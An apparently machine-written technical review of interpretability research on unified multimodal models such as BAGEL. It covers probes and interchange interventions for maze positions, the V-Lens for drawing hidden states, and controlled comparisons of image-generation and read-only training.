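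In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the direction also impaired a task with no spatial content, tracking the colours of objects as someone repainted them. Accuracy fell by 20.7 points when there were three repaintings and by 52.0 points when there were twelve. Solving a maze also requires a series of updates, so if removing such a direction made BAGEL worse at mazes, the cause could be a general loss of the ability to track changes.

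### A proposed test: swapping one position for another

A better test for the maze, proposed here, would use Wu and colleagues' masked solutions to replace one encoded position with another. We would run BAGEL on two mazes, a *donor* and a *recipient*, and save the hidden state at a placeholder in the donor. We would then insert it at a placeholder in the recipient, let BAGEL continue writing, and check whether its next moves fit the donor's cell.

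Researchers often call such swaps *interchange interventions*. According to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Cui and colleagues (2026) used them on vision-language models processing images to separate spatial mechanisms in the image encoder from those in the language model.

The recipient is the example maze, where the solver has just moved down from (3, 1) to (3, 3). A wall blocks the way down from there, and the route continues left. The donor is a different maze with the same goal, in which the solver has just moved down to (2, 3) and next goes right. In the recipient maze, the way to the goal from (2, 3) is down. Left, right and down therefore each have a different interpretation as the model's next move.

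| First direction after the swap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Left | BAGEL still acts from (3, 3), so the swap had no effect |
| Down | BAGEL acts from (2, 3) and uses the recipient's walls |
| Right | The hidden state carried the donor's next move |
| Up | The swap disrupted BAGEL's reasoning |

The test needs two mazes because, if both placeholders came from the same maze, a hidden state containing only the next move would produce the same result as one containing the cell. With two mazes, a model that uses the cell must combine it with walls absent from the donor. If BAGEL does this, it should write "down", even though a wall blocks that direction at the solver's true position, and then continue left and down to the goal.

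The solver should also arrive from the same direction in both mazes. Otherwise the inserted cell may conflict with the text before it. A model that avoids retracing its steps might fail to choose the correct move from the donor's cell because that move is opposite to the last written move.

In the original solution, the text between the placeholder for (3, 3) and the next direction mentions a wall that blocks further movement down. There is no such wall below (2, 3), so this remark should disappear if BAGEL is using the donor's cell. Similarly, if BAGEL takes the waypoints in its final answer from the placeholders, the list should contain 165, 246 instead of 246, 246.

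Swaps that should have no effect are useful checks. A swap before the first layer cannot change anything, because the placeholders' vectors are still identical, and a swap after the last layer can affect only the closing tag. Inserting a hidden state for (3, 3) from another maze should also leave the route unchanged. If the route changes, the swap is causing damage unrelated to position.

If BAGEL keeps going left, it might not be using the encoded position, or it might be recovering the true one from earlier placeholders and moves, much as Othello-GPT could partly restore the original board after a single edit. The swap should therefore cover the hidden states at several consecutive layers, and include the tags around the placeholder and any second placeholder for the same cell. A probe on the next placeholder that BAGEL writes could show whether BAGEL continued from the donor's cell or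 returned to the true one.

A successful swap would have limits too. The whole hidden state contains more than the cell, and may include the number of steps so far or features of the donor's picture. One can narrow the test by swapping only the part that a linear position probe reads:

*h*′ = *h*_R + *P*(*h*_D − *h*_R)

*h*_R and *h*_D are the hidden states from the recipient and the donor, and *P* projects onto the directions that affect the probe's predictions. There are at most eight independent directions, because adding the same amount to all five column scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only four independent differences matter for the column, and likewise for the row. If swapping eight of the 3,584 dimensions redirects BAGEL, the position is a much more likely cause than anything else in the hidden state. A good comparison would swap eight other dimensions and change the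 hidden state by the same amount. But the narrower test requires a linear probe that works, and Wu and colleagues report results only for MLPs.

One such pair of mazes is weak evidence, since BAGEL might write "down" by chance. With 200 pairs, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The directions should rotate across pairs, so that a general tendency to write "down" is not mistaken for success. It would be best to choose the layers using one set of pairs and report the results on another.

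### When the map between model and maze is too flexible

If the position is not encoded linearly, one could learn a more flexible way to swap it by training an invertible function φ that turns each hidden state into two parts, one for the cell and one for everything else. One would then exchange the cell part between donor and recipient, convert the result back with φ⁻¹, and let BAGEL continue. If the next moves fit the donor's cell, the network's computation appears to match an algorithm that stores a position and uses it.

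Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that such matches become trivial when the maps are flexible enough. The swap above combines the cell (2, 3) with everything else about the recipient maze, a combination that never occurred in the original data. A sufficiently flexible φ can therefore assign this combination to almost any hidden state, including one that makes BAGEL write "down" for an unrelated reason. φ can likewise choose a hidden state that produces the required direction for every other swap in a finite set. All the swaps would then succeed, even though φ would have solved the mazes and BAGEL might not represent positions at all. Even a network with random weights could pass in principle, provided that it can produce all four directions.

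The objection resembles the worry about a probe that adds up the moves, but it is more serious because it applies to causal evidence, which should have settled what the probe could not. It applies less to some interventions than to others. Li and colleagues used a nonlinear probe to edit the model's representation of the Othello board, but they had trained the probe to read the board, not to produce particular moves, so the predicted moves were still an independent test. Nanda and colleagues' edits used only one direction for each state of a square, which left even less room for the method to produce the result itself.

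Exchanging whole hidden states in the maze avoids the problem because it requires no learned function. Swapping only the part read by a linear probe is also fairly safe if the probe is trained only on positions and never adjusted to make the swaps succeed. A learned nonlinear map would need stricter checks. One would have to fit it on some mazes and cells, test it on others, and train an equally flexible map on the random-weights version of BAGEL. If that version did nearly as well, the success would be weak evidence of how BAGEL solves mazes.

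## Drawing hidden states with the model's own image generator

A unified model can already turn the hidden states of text into pictures, so one can inspect those states without fitting a function that maps them to positions. *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) does this with the *V-Lens*, a method that inserts the hidden state of one text token into a request for a picture and has the same model draw it.

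One of their questions is "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" BAGEL answers "Africa" without writing the word "elephant", but the hidden state of "animal" in this question produces a picture of an elephant. If the method also worked for mazes, one could draw the hidden state of a "masked" placeholder and see where the marker is.

### From a hidden state to a picture

Braun and colleagues first run the model on the source text without generating an image, and save the hidden state of the chosen token as it enters layer ℓ, the *extraction layer*. They then give the model a separate request, "a photo of a thing", and replace the hidden state of "thing" with the saved one as it enters layer *R*, the *insertion layer*. The later layers process the altered request as usual. In BAGEL, these layers belong to the understanding expert, and the generation expert uses the request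 through the shared attention at every layer.

Hidden states differ in their average and spread from layer to layer, so the V-Lens adjusts the saved state *h* before inserting it:

*x* = *h* − μ_ℓ

*v* = μ_R + s_R *Dx* / ‖*Dx*‖

Here μ_ℓ and μ_R are the average hidden states at the extraction and insertion layers. Subtracting μ_ℓ removes what tokens at the extraction layer have in common. *D* multiplies each number in *x* by the ratio of its usual spread at the insertion layer to that at the extraction layer. The last step places the result at the typical distance s_R from μ_R.

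Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and *x* = (3, 4). If the first number varies twice as much at the insertion layer and the second varies equally at both layers, then *Dx* = (6, 4), which has a length of about 7.2. Scaling this to length s_R = 10 gives about (8.3, 5.5), and adding μ_R gives the vector to insert.

The averages, spreads and distances come from 124 passages of ordinary text. The image generator serves as the decoder and has already learned to draw from the hidden states of written requests, so the method doesn't use pictures to fit one. This is an advantage over a trained probe, which may learn to compute the property it is supposed to read.

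The adjustment mattered little for BAGEL. In a test with 35 questions about unnamed objects, the V-Lens recovered the object in 10, the same number as copying the hidden state unchanged. It helped more with Show-o2, where the V-Lens recovered the object in 15 of 30 questions, compared with 8 for unchanged copying.

### Why BAGEL draws only from early layers

To choose the insertion layer, Braun and colleagues took the hidden states of 12 common nouns from a plain sentence, inserted each at the layer it came from, and had BAGEL draw the result. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, ranked 100 possible names for each picture. BAGEL drew all 12 objects recognisably at layers 2, 4 and 8, but only eight at layer 12 and none from layer 16 onward. They therefore set *R* to layer 8 of BAGEL's 28, the latest tested layer with a perfect score.

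BAGEL's design probably explains the limit. When the replacement comes at a late layer, the generation expert has already read the ordinary word "thing" in most of its layers.

For mazes, this means that a state from a middle or late layer has to move back to layer 8. The V-Lens can correct for differences in average and spread between the two layers, but if they represent columns and rows along different directions, the generator may not be able to use the position it receives.

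### Tests with words and unnamed objects

Braun and colleagues drew each hidden state three times from different random noise. Three vision-language models chose the main subject of each picture from a few options. A hidden state counted as a success if at least two judges picked the intended object in at least two of the three pictures. The panel correctly identified 146 of 156 pictures with known subjects.

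One test used 20 words with two meanings. Each word appeared twice in a sentence, once with each meaning, such as a furry bat asleep in an attic and a wooden bat among baseball equipment. BAGEL succeeded on a word only if both pictures showed the right meaning. Averaged over the two possible orders, it succeeded on 12.5 of the 20 words (62.5%), compared with about 31% when the researchers randomly swapped the labels.

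A harder test used 30 pairs of questions that describe different objects but end the description with the same word. For example, the descriptions of an elephant and a walrus both end with "tusks". BAGEL's pictures showed both objects for only two pairs, which is not significantly above chance.

The two-hop questions, such as the one about the biggest land animal, gave better results. The analysis of each model included only those of the 16 questions that it answered correctly without naming the connecting object. Pictures drawn from BAGEL's hidden states at the last word of the description showed the connecting object for 10 of 15 questions.

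| Model | Insertion layer | Two meanings (of 20) | Unnamed pairs (of 30) | Two-hop, description's last word | Two-hop, best later token and layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 8 of 28 | 12.5 | 2 | 10/15 | 5/15 |
| Show-o2 | 27 of 28 | 15 | 8 | 10/15 | 12/15 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 24 of 42 | 15 | 4 | 10/14 | 13/14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 9 of 32 | 15 | 6 | 8/12 | 1/12 |

The two-hop test is easier because it requires only one picture per question. The last word may already suggest the object, as "webs" suggests a spider, whereas in the paired test the same word has to produce two different objects. The low paired score is more relevant to mazes, where every placeholder is the same word and only the context distinguishes the cells.

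A test on Show-o2 gave a more encouraging result. The model was asked to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated object, such as a bicycle. Some hidden states in the copied sentence produced a picture of that object, and 97 of the 105 successful readings came from the word "the". The hidden state of a word with almost no meaning can therefore encode an object that the generator can draw, much as a placeholder's would have to encode a maze cell. The test did not include BAGEL.

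### Fading towards the last layers

In most of the models, the unnamed object became harder to draw from the final layers. At the token just before Show-o2's answer, pictures drawn from layer 24 showed the object in 11 of 15 questions, while those from layer 27 showed it in none. The lens still worked at layer 27, since it recovered all 15 objects when a plain sentence named them. The object had therefore either faded from that token's hidden state or changed into a form the generator couldn't draw.

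The results for Janus-Pro are less clear. Its pictures showed the unnamed object in four of six questions at layer 8 and in none at the last layer, but they also showed plainly named objects less often, falling from 14 of 15 to 6 of 15. In Liquid, another unified model, the unnamed object could still be drawn in 11 of 13 questions up to the last layer.

The fading resembles the drop in probe accuracy that Wu and colleagues found in the last layers of pre-trained BAGEL, and the two may have the same cause.

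Braun and colleagues also compared the pictures with methods that translate hidden states into words. The simplest, the *logit lens*, applies the model's own word-prediction layer to an earlier hidden state. At BAGEL's insertion layer, the unnamed object was never among the logit lens's ten most likely words, although the pictures showed it for 10 of 15 questions. In HunyuanImage-3.0, the logit lens found the object at later tokens for 8 of 12 questions and the pictures showed it for only one, so an object's absence from a picture is poor evidence that the information is missing.

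### Training a hidden state to be drawable

The same researchers used a procedure they call *lens tuning* to train models through the V-Lens. Each text names two things and then refers to one as "it". For example, after a sentence about a candle and a sandwich, "it" means the sandwich in "He ate it" and the candle in "He lit it". In BAGEL, the hidden state of "it" initially produced the right object in both texts for only 2% of the 120 test pairs.

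For each training text, the researchers used a picture of the right object that BAGEL had drawn from its name. They mixed its compressed form *z* with random noise ε:

*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *z* + *t* ε

loss = average of ‖*f*(*z*ₜ, *t*, *c*(*h*)) − (ε − *z*)‖²

Here *f* is the generator's prediction and *c*(*h*) is the drawing request containing the hidden state of "it". This is flow matching again, but with *t* = 1 as pure noise. The generator stays fixed, and training changes only small adapters in BAGEL's layers 0 to 7, which adjust the hidden state so that the generator can draw the right object from it. After 600 updates, the success rate on unseen texts was 86%.

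This increase does not mean that lens tuning uncovered pictures that were already there. When asked in words, BAGEL named the right object in 78% of the test texts before training and 74% afterwards. It had the information even when the lens showed almost nothing, and making it drawable did not improve the model's answers.

Lens tuning can also teach a model to draw false pictures. In another experiment, Show-o2 read stories about objects that change, such as bread left in a toaster. After training on pictures of the wrong outcome, it drew that outcome for 49 to 56 of the 80 stories, up from 33. But the number of questions it answered correctly barely changed, from 29 before training to 27 or 28 after.

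Pictures of the right outcome improved Show-o2's answers from 36% to 50% correct. In a second set of stories, Braun and colleagues moved the trained hidden states of the object's name into the original model at every layer, which raised its score from 41 to between 47 and 49 out of 56. This suggests that the drawable states have some connection to the answers, but the swap also transfers everything else in those states.

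Lens-tuning BAGEL on maze positions and then drawing the correct cells would show that training can make positions drawable. Finding out what BAGEL represented after ordinary maze training would require using the lens without lens-tuning.

### Decoders trained on mazes

*Latent Sketchpad* (2025) uses trained components to produce pictures of mazes from hidden states. It adds image output to the vision-language models Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A *Vision Head* with ten attention layers converts hidden states into visual latents, the kind of vectors that the model's image encoder produces. The head also receives the latents of earlier pictures. A separate *Sketch Decoder*, trained on a dataset of 50 million simple drawings, converts the latents into a sketch.

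The training set contains 47,800 mazes of up to 5×5 cells. The written solutions use relative moves such as "turn left" and "go forward", without coordinates. After every four to six moves, the Vision Head has to produce a picture of the route so far. Its training target is the encoding of the correct picture.

On 500 test mazes, the last sketch almost always preserved the layout. Gemma3 drew a valid route to the goal in 75.6% of the mazes and Qwen2.5-VL in 66.6%. Some of the other sketches showed routes that crossed walls or jumped to distant cells. Sketching raised Gemma3's success rate from 70.0% to 72.2% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 52.6% to 53.0%. Qwen2.5-VL therefore drew a valid route but gave the wrong moves in at least 13.6% of the mazes.

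These sketches are weak evidence about what the hidden states already contained. The Vision Head is large, receives the earlier pictures as input, and is trained on the correct ones, so it could compute the new position itself. Training the same head on a backbone with random weights would help show how much the head itself contributes.

A smaller decoder reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) froze a world model and trained a lightweight decoder to reconstruct the model's observations in environments such as TwoRoom. Since the world model had received those observations as input, a good reconstruction shows that its latents preserved them, but not that it inferred anything unseen.

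*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) visualises concepts without a trained decoder or an image generator. It starts with the vector for a concept such as "Jupiter" in the vision-language model Gemma 3 and adjusts an image until the image's representation aligns with that vector. At layer 1, more than half of the images showed recognisable features of animals, activities or seasons. This method would also work on models that cannot generate images, but recognisable features are much less precise than the position of a cell in a grid.

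Even a picture that the model generates for its own reasoning may have little effect on its answer. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (Luo, Dugad et al., 2026) found that corrupting visual latents hurt four models far less than corrupting their text. In contrast, *WM-VLM* (Zha, Wang et al., 2026) found that removing or corrupting visual states sharply reduced accuracy on rotation puzzles in a model trained first to generate those states and then to reason with them. But on three-dimensional puzzles with shapes or cube counts absent from the training data, the generated state was closest to the correct picture in only 13.4% of cases, while the model answered 71.8% of the questions correctly. A visual state may therefore be useful even when it would make a poor picture.

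### What a maze version would have to show

The V-Lens has worked on objects, colours and visible changes, but Braun and colleagues say they have not established that it reliably reads numbers or relations. A maze position requires both a column and a row. Their closest test to reading both at once combined the hidden states of a colour word and a pronoun to draw, for example, a red car. BAGEL failed on all seven held-out pairs, although it drew all seven correctly from written requests.

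The generator can also add content that didn't come from the hidden state. When given only the last word of the description and no hidden state, BAGEL still drew the intended object for 7 of 44 questions in one set, though for none of 35 in another. Such additions are harder to notice in mazes, because a red dot in any cell looks like an answer, whereas a teapot drawn for a question about an elephant is obviously wrong. The generator might also change the walls, as Liquid often did when it was trained to draw mazes in *Latent Sketchpad*. Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* that plausible but incorrect pictures can mislead the models that use them.

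A better request, proposed here, would give BAGEL a picture of an empty 5×5 grid and ask it to put a red dot in a cell. The hidden state would take the place of the cell's name in the request. Because the picture would have no walls or goal, the generator could not work out the route from it. A program could locate the dot, so the test would not need judges.

The first check is whether BAGEL puts the dot in the right place when the request names the cell in words. BAGEL may fail even here, since *mentis oculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer et al., 2026) found that unified models make drawing errors in visual puzzles. If it does, failures with placeholders would not be evidence about its hidden states. The second check uses hidden states from sentences that name the cell. Both checks, and the choice of insertion layer, need repeating on the fine-tuned model, because training on the implicit format changes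 the weights that process text without giving the generator any practice in drawing from the new hidden states.

One would insert the placeholders' hidden states only after that, again scoring the start and goal separately. For the other cells, random placement would be right 4% of the time, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for 200 independent placeholders. Braun and colleagues report that BAGEL takes nine seconds per picture, so drawing each of the 200 placeholders three times would take about an hour and a half per extraction layer.

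The pairs of mazes with identical text would be especially useful. If the dot lands in the right cell for both, neither the wording nor the generator's biases can explain the result.

One weakness would remain, because BAGEL's 20 layers after the insertion still process the hidden state and might convert a record of moves into a position. If a linear probe could read the same cell directly from the same hidden state, this explanation would be much less likely.

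## Comparing unified models with models that only read images

Only a model that generates images can turn its own hidden states into images, but other models may also encode positions in their hidden states. Deng and colleagues started BAGEL's language model from Qwen2.5, which was trained only on text, and then trained it to read and generate images. BAGEL could have learned to represent a maze position at any of these stages.

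Wu and colleagues probed three versions of BAGEL, but comparing them does not separate the effects of the training stages, because the pre-trained version differs from the random version in all of its training. They leave comparing the hidden states of unified models and vision-language models to future work, and suggest that unified models "may capture complementary aspects of world knowledge".

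Image generation may not be necessary for a model to represent positions in a maze. The probe became near-perfect only after fine-tuning on the implicit format, which contains no pictures to generate, so a vision-language model could go through the same fine-tuning. Text-only models can also represent places on a grid, since Arghal and colleagues read an agent's approximate location from GPT-OSS-20B. Training on image generation may still have made positions easier for BAGEL to learn, but the interventions that compared BAGEL with Qwen2.5-7B could not show whether it did.

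### The same tasks with Qwen2.5-VL

Wu and colleagues did compare the behaviour of the two kinds of model. They wanted to check that generation training had not weakened BAGEL's reasoning in text, which would have made pictures look more useful than they are. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which, like BAGEL, started from Qwen2.5, on the same written solutions they had used for BAGEL. The tasks were paper folding, multi-hop manipulation and cube projection (the task with the stack of cubes).

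With implicit and verbal world modelling, Qwen2.5-VL did about as well as BAGEL, but it did worse than BAGEL did when generating pictures. Wu and colleagues then trained both models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. Both improved. When reasoning in text, they remained roughly level with each other and did worse than BAGEL did when generating pictures.

The comparison holds the written solutions and the original language model constant, but not the image encoder, the images seen in earlier training or the fine-tuning software. Training to generate images could therefore have helped BAGEL while some other difference held it back by a similar amount.

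Wu and colleagues did not include mazes in this comparison or probe Qwen2.5-VL. Du and colleagues' experiments show that Qwen2.5-VL can learn to solve mazes without generating images. They don't show whether it represents its position the way BAGEL does.

### Training with and without image generation

A cleaner test is to train two copies of one model and teach only one to generate images. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Its models take in and produce raw pixels without a pre-trained image encoder or VAE, so they have to learn visual features during training.

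One copy learned from about 78 million examples of reading images. The other learned from the same amount of this data plus roughly 185 million examples of generating or editing images. Each copy used a single set of weights to process both text and images.

The researchers then froze the models and trained probes on the hidden states of image tokens at each layer. The probes classified the whole picture, labelled the object or surface at each point, and estimated depth. The probes did better on the copy that had learned to generate images, most clearly in the early and middle layers.

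Generation training can therefore come with more readable hidden states even when two models start from the same language model. But the second copy was also trained on far more images, so the training objective may not be the only cause. Another difference is that these probes read image tokens, while the maze probe reads a text token.

The effect of adding image generation on ordinary benchmark scores depended on the architecture. When all tokens shared one set of weights, adding generation raised the average score on vision-centred and spatial tests from 60.7 to 61.8. When all image tokens used separate weights from text tokens, it lowered the average from 59.5 to 57.5.

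A third design, the closest to BAGEL's, uses one set of weights for text and input images and another for images being generated. It scored 62.4. Without generation, the second set would have nothing to process and the model would be the same as the read-only model that scored 60.7, so the two scores are fairly comparable. However, the researchers trained the third model to reconstruct partly masked images as well. The layer-by-layer probes they report are for the first design.

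An experiment on geometry problems controlled for the effect of training on extra images. One model learned to draw and edit geometric diagrams, while another received the same diagrams but learned to describe them, or the edits, in words. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.1% without this data, 67.5% with descriptions and 69.1% with drawing. About half of the improvement therefore required no image generation. On one of the four benchmarks, descriptions helped slightly more than drawing.

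Another experiment comes closer to testing whether models can track something that nobody has drawn. Wu, Diao and colleagues gave their models only the code of an SVG file, which describes a picture as a series of drawing commands, and asked how the picture would look. Training the models both to turn pictures into code and to turn code into pictures raised accuracy on these questions. Part of the gain may come from practice, since a model that learns to draw from code practises the same step that the questions require. BAGEL gets no comparable practice from the implicit format.

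### Predicting image features

In *UMM-JEPA*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) controlled for extra data in the probe experiment itself. They also began with Qwen3-1.7B and added a SigLIP2 image encoder, the type BAGEL uses. Their model, UMM-JEPA, learns to predict an image's SigLIP2 features rather than generate its pixels. It first predicts a coarse version of four tokens, then versions of 16, 64 and 256 tokens.

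UMM-JEPA trained on 65 billion tokens, including 10 billion from the images and captions used for this prediction. The control, a version of the read-only baseline Qwen-VL, trained on the same tokens but learned to caption those images instead.

The researchers trained linear probes on the final hidden states of image tokens from 500 photographs and tested them on 1,000. The object-mask probe predicts which of 80 kinds of object, or background, covers the centre of each image patch. Its score for each kind is the number of patches that both the probe and the true labels assign to that kind, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The overall score is the average over all kinds, as a percentage. The same-object probe predicts whether two patches belong to the same object, and guessing is right about half the time.

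| Model | What it learned to generate | Object-mask score | Same-object accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | No images | 22.97 | 61.28% |
| Qwen-VL with the extra data | No images | 23.21 | 61.89% |
| Show-o2, retrained | Compressed images, by flow matching | 23.90 | 63.37% |
| UMM-VQ | Image tokens from a fixed vocabulary | 24.61 | 63.58% |
| UMM-JEPA | SigLIP2 features | 27.58 | 68.06% |

The extra data barely changed Qwen-VL's scores, so it does not explain UMM-JEPA's lead. The training objective is the most likely cause, but UMM-JEPA differs from the control in other ways. All tokens of an image can attend to one another in UMM-JEPA, whereas a token in Qwen-VL can attend only to earlier ones. That could help a probe that reads one patch at a time. When Zhou and colleagues tested this attention change alone, it made little difference to benchmark scores, but they report no probe results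 for that version. UMM-JEPA was also trained on an additional reconstruction task.

The Show-o2 result is the most relevant to BAGEL, which also generates compressed images by flow matching. Show-o2 beat the control by only 0.7 points on object masks and 1.5 points on same-object accuracy, and these gains could be normal variation between training runs. UMM-JEPA's much larger gain came from a target that BAGEL's image generation does not use.

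Fine-tuning can also shrink such differences. After every model trained on the same 120,000 examples of image understanding, UMM-JEPA's lead over Qwen-VL fell from 15.4 points to 0.04 on ChartQA, which tests chart reading, and from 13.9 points to 2.4 on RefCOCO, which tests whether a model can locate a described object. Even if generation training gave BAGEL an early advantage on maze positions, a vision-language model might catch up after training on the same solutions.

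In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to image tokens in every layer after the 16th of 28. UMM-JEPA's accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, while Qwen-VL's did not fall. If generation training leads text tokens to use the image in later layers, that training could affect the maze placeholders too. But 2.7 points is only eight of 300 questions, and this comparison used the version of Qwen-VL that had not received the extra data.

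### Differences between reading and generating

Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *What Generation Knows*, compared the features used for reading and for generating images within each of six unified models, including BAGEL. They used 2,084 pairs of nearly identical pictures that differed in an object, an attribute such as colour, a count or a spatial relation.

To measure how strongly the features responded to each change, they took one minus the cosine similarity between the two pictures' features at each position on a 16×16 grid. They averaged this over every 2×2 block, kept the largest average and took its logarithm. They then subtracted the same measure for a control picture, altered in the same region by an equal amount in pixel values. A positive result means the features respond more to a meaningful change than to an equally large change in appearance.

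The generation features were more sensitive in all 24 combinations of model and type of change. Shuffling blocks of the pictures reduced this difference in all 24, so the difference depends partly on spatial layout.

This comparison holds the model and the pictures constant but not the image encoder. BAGEL's generation path starts with FLUX's VAE, so some of the sensitivity may come from the VAE rather than from anything BAGEL learned. The analysis also includes no model that only reads images.

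Ru and colleagues then added attention layers that let text tokens retrieve the generation features directly. With these layers, BAGEL scored 47.1% on VStar-Bench, which tests the perception of small details, compared with 39.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On OmniSpatial, a test of spatial reasoning, it scored 34.5%, compared with 31.9%. Better access to the features may not explain the whole gain, because the layers also add trainable weights and the researchers first used a million images to train the module that compresses the features. Still, the result suggests that BAGEL's text tokens do not normally receive everything useful in the generation features, so one cannot assume that a maze placeholder benefits from those features.

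Yang, Kong and Rao (2026), in *Pseudo-Unification*, are more sceptical about how far unified models combine their abilities. They measured the entropy of hidden states in ten unified models. For *n* token vectors *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, they computed

*K*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

*A* = *K* / trace(*K*)

*H* = log(trace(*A*^α)) / (1 − α), with α = 1.01

Here σ sets how far apart two vectors must be to count as different. *H* is zero if all the vectors are identical and reaches its maximum, log *n*, if they are all far apart.

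In BAGEL, the entropy of text prompts dropped in the early layers and later settled between 5 and 6, while the entropy of images started near 9 and stayed there. By a related measure, nearly all the models generated text that was less predictable from the prompt than their generated images were. The researchers call this split "pseudo-unification", meaning that the models share parameters but process text and images differently.

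Some of the gap may reflect length, which the formula does not correct for. The maximum score is log *n*, so an image of a thousand tokens can score higher than a prompt of a hundred tokens regardless of what the model has learned.

Two findings bear on where BAGEL's representations come from. Models built on the same language model had similar entropy for text, which suggests that language pre-training has a lasting influence. One of the ten models was a version of BAGEL with extra training in reconstructing images. This additional generation training hardly changed how spread out the hidden states were. Entropy was 6.20 for one type of text prompt and 9.70 for one type of image, compared with 6.39 and 9.73 for the original.

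But entropy does not measure what the hidden states encode. A maze position could be encoded in a few of BAGEL's 3,584 dimensions, so two models could have the same entropy even if only one represented the position. Yang, Kong and Rao also did not test any read-only models. Their findings are compatible with the better probe scores after generation training, because image tokens can become more informative while text and images remain organised differently.

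### A matched experiment for mazes

One could find out where BAGEL's position code comes from by running the same probe on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and BAGEL, before and after fine-tuning each on the same masked solutions. All three have 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers, so the probes can be the same size. The scores should count exact cells and leave out the start and the goal.

Qwen2.5 cannot take images as input, so it would need the maze as text. The text could list the pairs of connected cells, as Spies and colleagues do. A 5×5 maze with one route between any two cells has 24 such pairs. This makes the task quite different, because the model no longer has to find walls in an image and can follow a corridor by looking up the next pair. The list also names every cell, so a hidden state may contain a coordinate copied from the prompt.

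Drawing the maze with keyboard characters would avoid writing the coordinates, but language models often combine several characters into one token, so cells in the same column may not line up in a way the model can use. A low score could then result from Qwen2.5 failing to read the drawing rather than from an inability to track a position.

With either format, comparing Qwen2.5 on text with BAGEL on pictures would mix the effect of the model with that of the input. All three models should therefore solve the text mazes, and the two multimodal models should also solve the picture mazes. Each model should also read the masked solutions without the maze, to provide a baseline for how much the wording alone reveals.

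| Main source of the position code | Text mazes, before fine-tuning | Picture mazes, before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language pre-training | All three similar and above the baseline | Qwen2.5-VL and BAGEL similar and above the baseline | All improve at a similar rate |
| Learning to read images | Qwen2.5-VL and BAGEL ahead of Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL and BAGEL similar and above the baseline | Qwen2.5 needs more solutions |
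| Learning to generate images | BAGEL ahead of both | BAGEL ahead of Qwen2.5-VL | BAGEL needs the fewest solutions |
| Maze fine-tuning itself | All near the baseline | Both near the baseline | All start low and end high |

The final scores after fine-tuning may not distinguish the models, because all of them could end up near 100%. It would be more informative to fine-tune on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and more solutions and compare how quickly the position becomes readable. With 480 test mazes, a gap of less than about six percentage points between two models could be due to chance if errors cluster within mazes.

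If Qwen2.5-VL matched BAGEL, image generation would not be necessary for a readable position. If BAGEL scored higher, the result would be harder to interpret, because the two models also differ in their encoders and training data. One check that takes little compute is to run BAGEL twice, first with the maze encoded by SigLIP2 alone and then by both SigLIP2 and the VAE. If the second run scored higher, the VAE's features would be contributing directly.

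To show that generation training itself caused the lead, an experiment would need two copies of one model, as in Wu, Diao and colleagues' study. The copy that only reads images would learn captions for the same images, as in Zhou and colleagues' control. A smaller version could start from BAGEL and use a separate set of mazes. One copy would learn to draw the marker after each move, and the other would learn to write its coordinates. Both would then train on the same masked solutions. If positions became readable sooner in the copy that had learned to draw, BAGEL would have learned something from generating images that it did not learn from writing the same positions.

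## Checking whether a readable position amounts to a model of the maze

BAGEL's position code is only part of a model of the maze as Wu and colleagues define it. A network could represent the current cell, the layout of the walls, or the rule for how moves change the cell without representing the other two. Wu and colleagues trained their probe only on the current cell.

High accuracy in reading out the cell implies that BAGEL has some information about the walls. In the example maze, BAGEL cannot represent (3, 3) as the end of the downward corridor without having picked up from the picture that there is a wall below it. But if the maze has exactly one route between any two cells, it has 24 openings, and the solution passes through only seven of them. BAGEL could look up those seven one at a time as the text reaches them and never represent the rest of the maze. The positions are even weaker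 evidence that BAGEL represents the rule that walls block movement, because every move in the example succeeds. Nobody has tested what BAGEL represents when the text describes someone trying to walk through a wall.

### Reading the walls from one token

The first evidence that a transformer can represent a whole maze layout came in December 2023, from models thousands of times smaller than BAGEL. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) trained them on mazes written as text lists of connections, a format also used in the later study by Spies and colleagues. One model, Hallway, has about 1.2 million parameters and was trained only on mazes without forks. Another, Jirpy, has about 9.6 million and was trained on mazes with many forks.

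They probed a single token, the marker that opens the route, which comes after the full description of the maze. For every layer *l*, cell (*x*, *y*) and direction *d*, they trained one vector *p* and predicted a wall whenever

*R*ₗ · *p*ₗ(*x*, *y*, *d*) > 0.5

where *R*ₗ is the token's hidden state after layer *l*. A 6×6 maze needs 144 such probes per layer, each for one yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a wall to the right of (3, 1).

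In Jirpy, probe accuracy was highest at layer 2 of 12 and fell in later layers. Across a wider set of models, five solved mazes well and had probe accuracy above 90%. Accuracy also peaked at layer 2 in four of these, and at layer 3 in the other. In models that solved mazes poorly, probe accuracy never exceeded 80%.

In a 6×6 maze with one route between any two cells, these figures should be compared with 65%, not 50%. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the outer walls are always there, so a probe for an outer wall can be perfect without reading anything. Outer walls make up 24 of the 144 cell sides. The 60 inner borders, each counted from both sides, make up the other 120, of which 70 are open. Always answering "wall" at the edge and "open" elsewhere therefore scores 65%. A set of probes with 90% accuracy overall would read about 88% of the inner borders correctly and misread roughly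 seven of the 60, so most of the layout would be readable, but not all of it.

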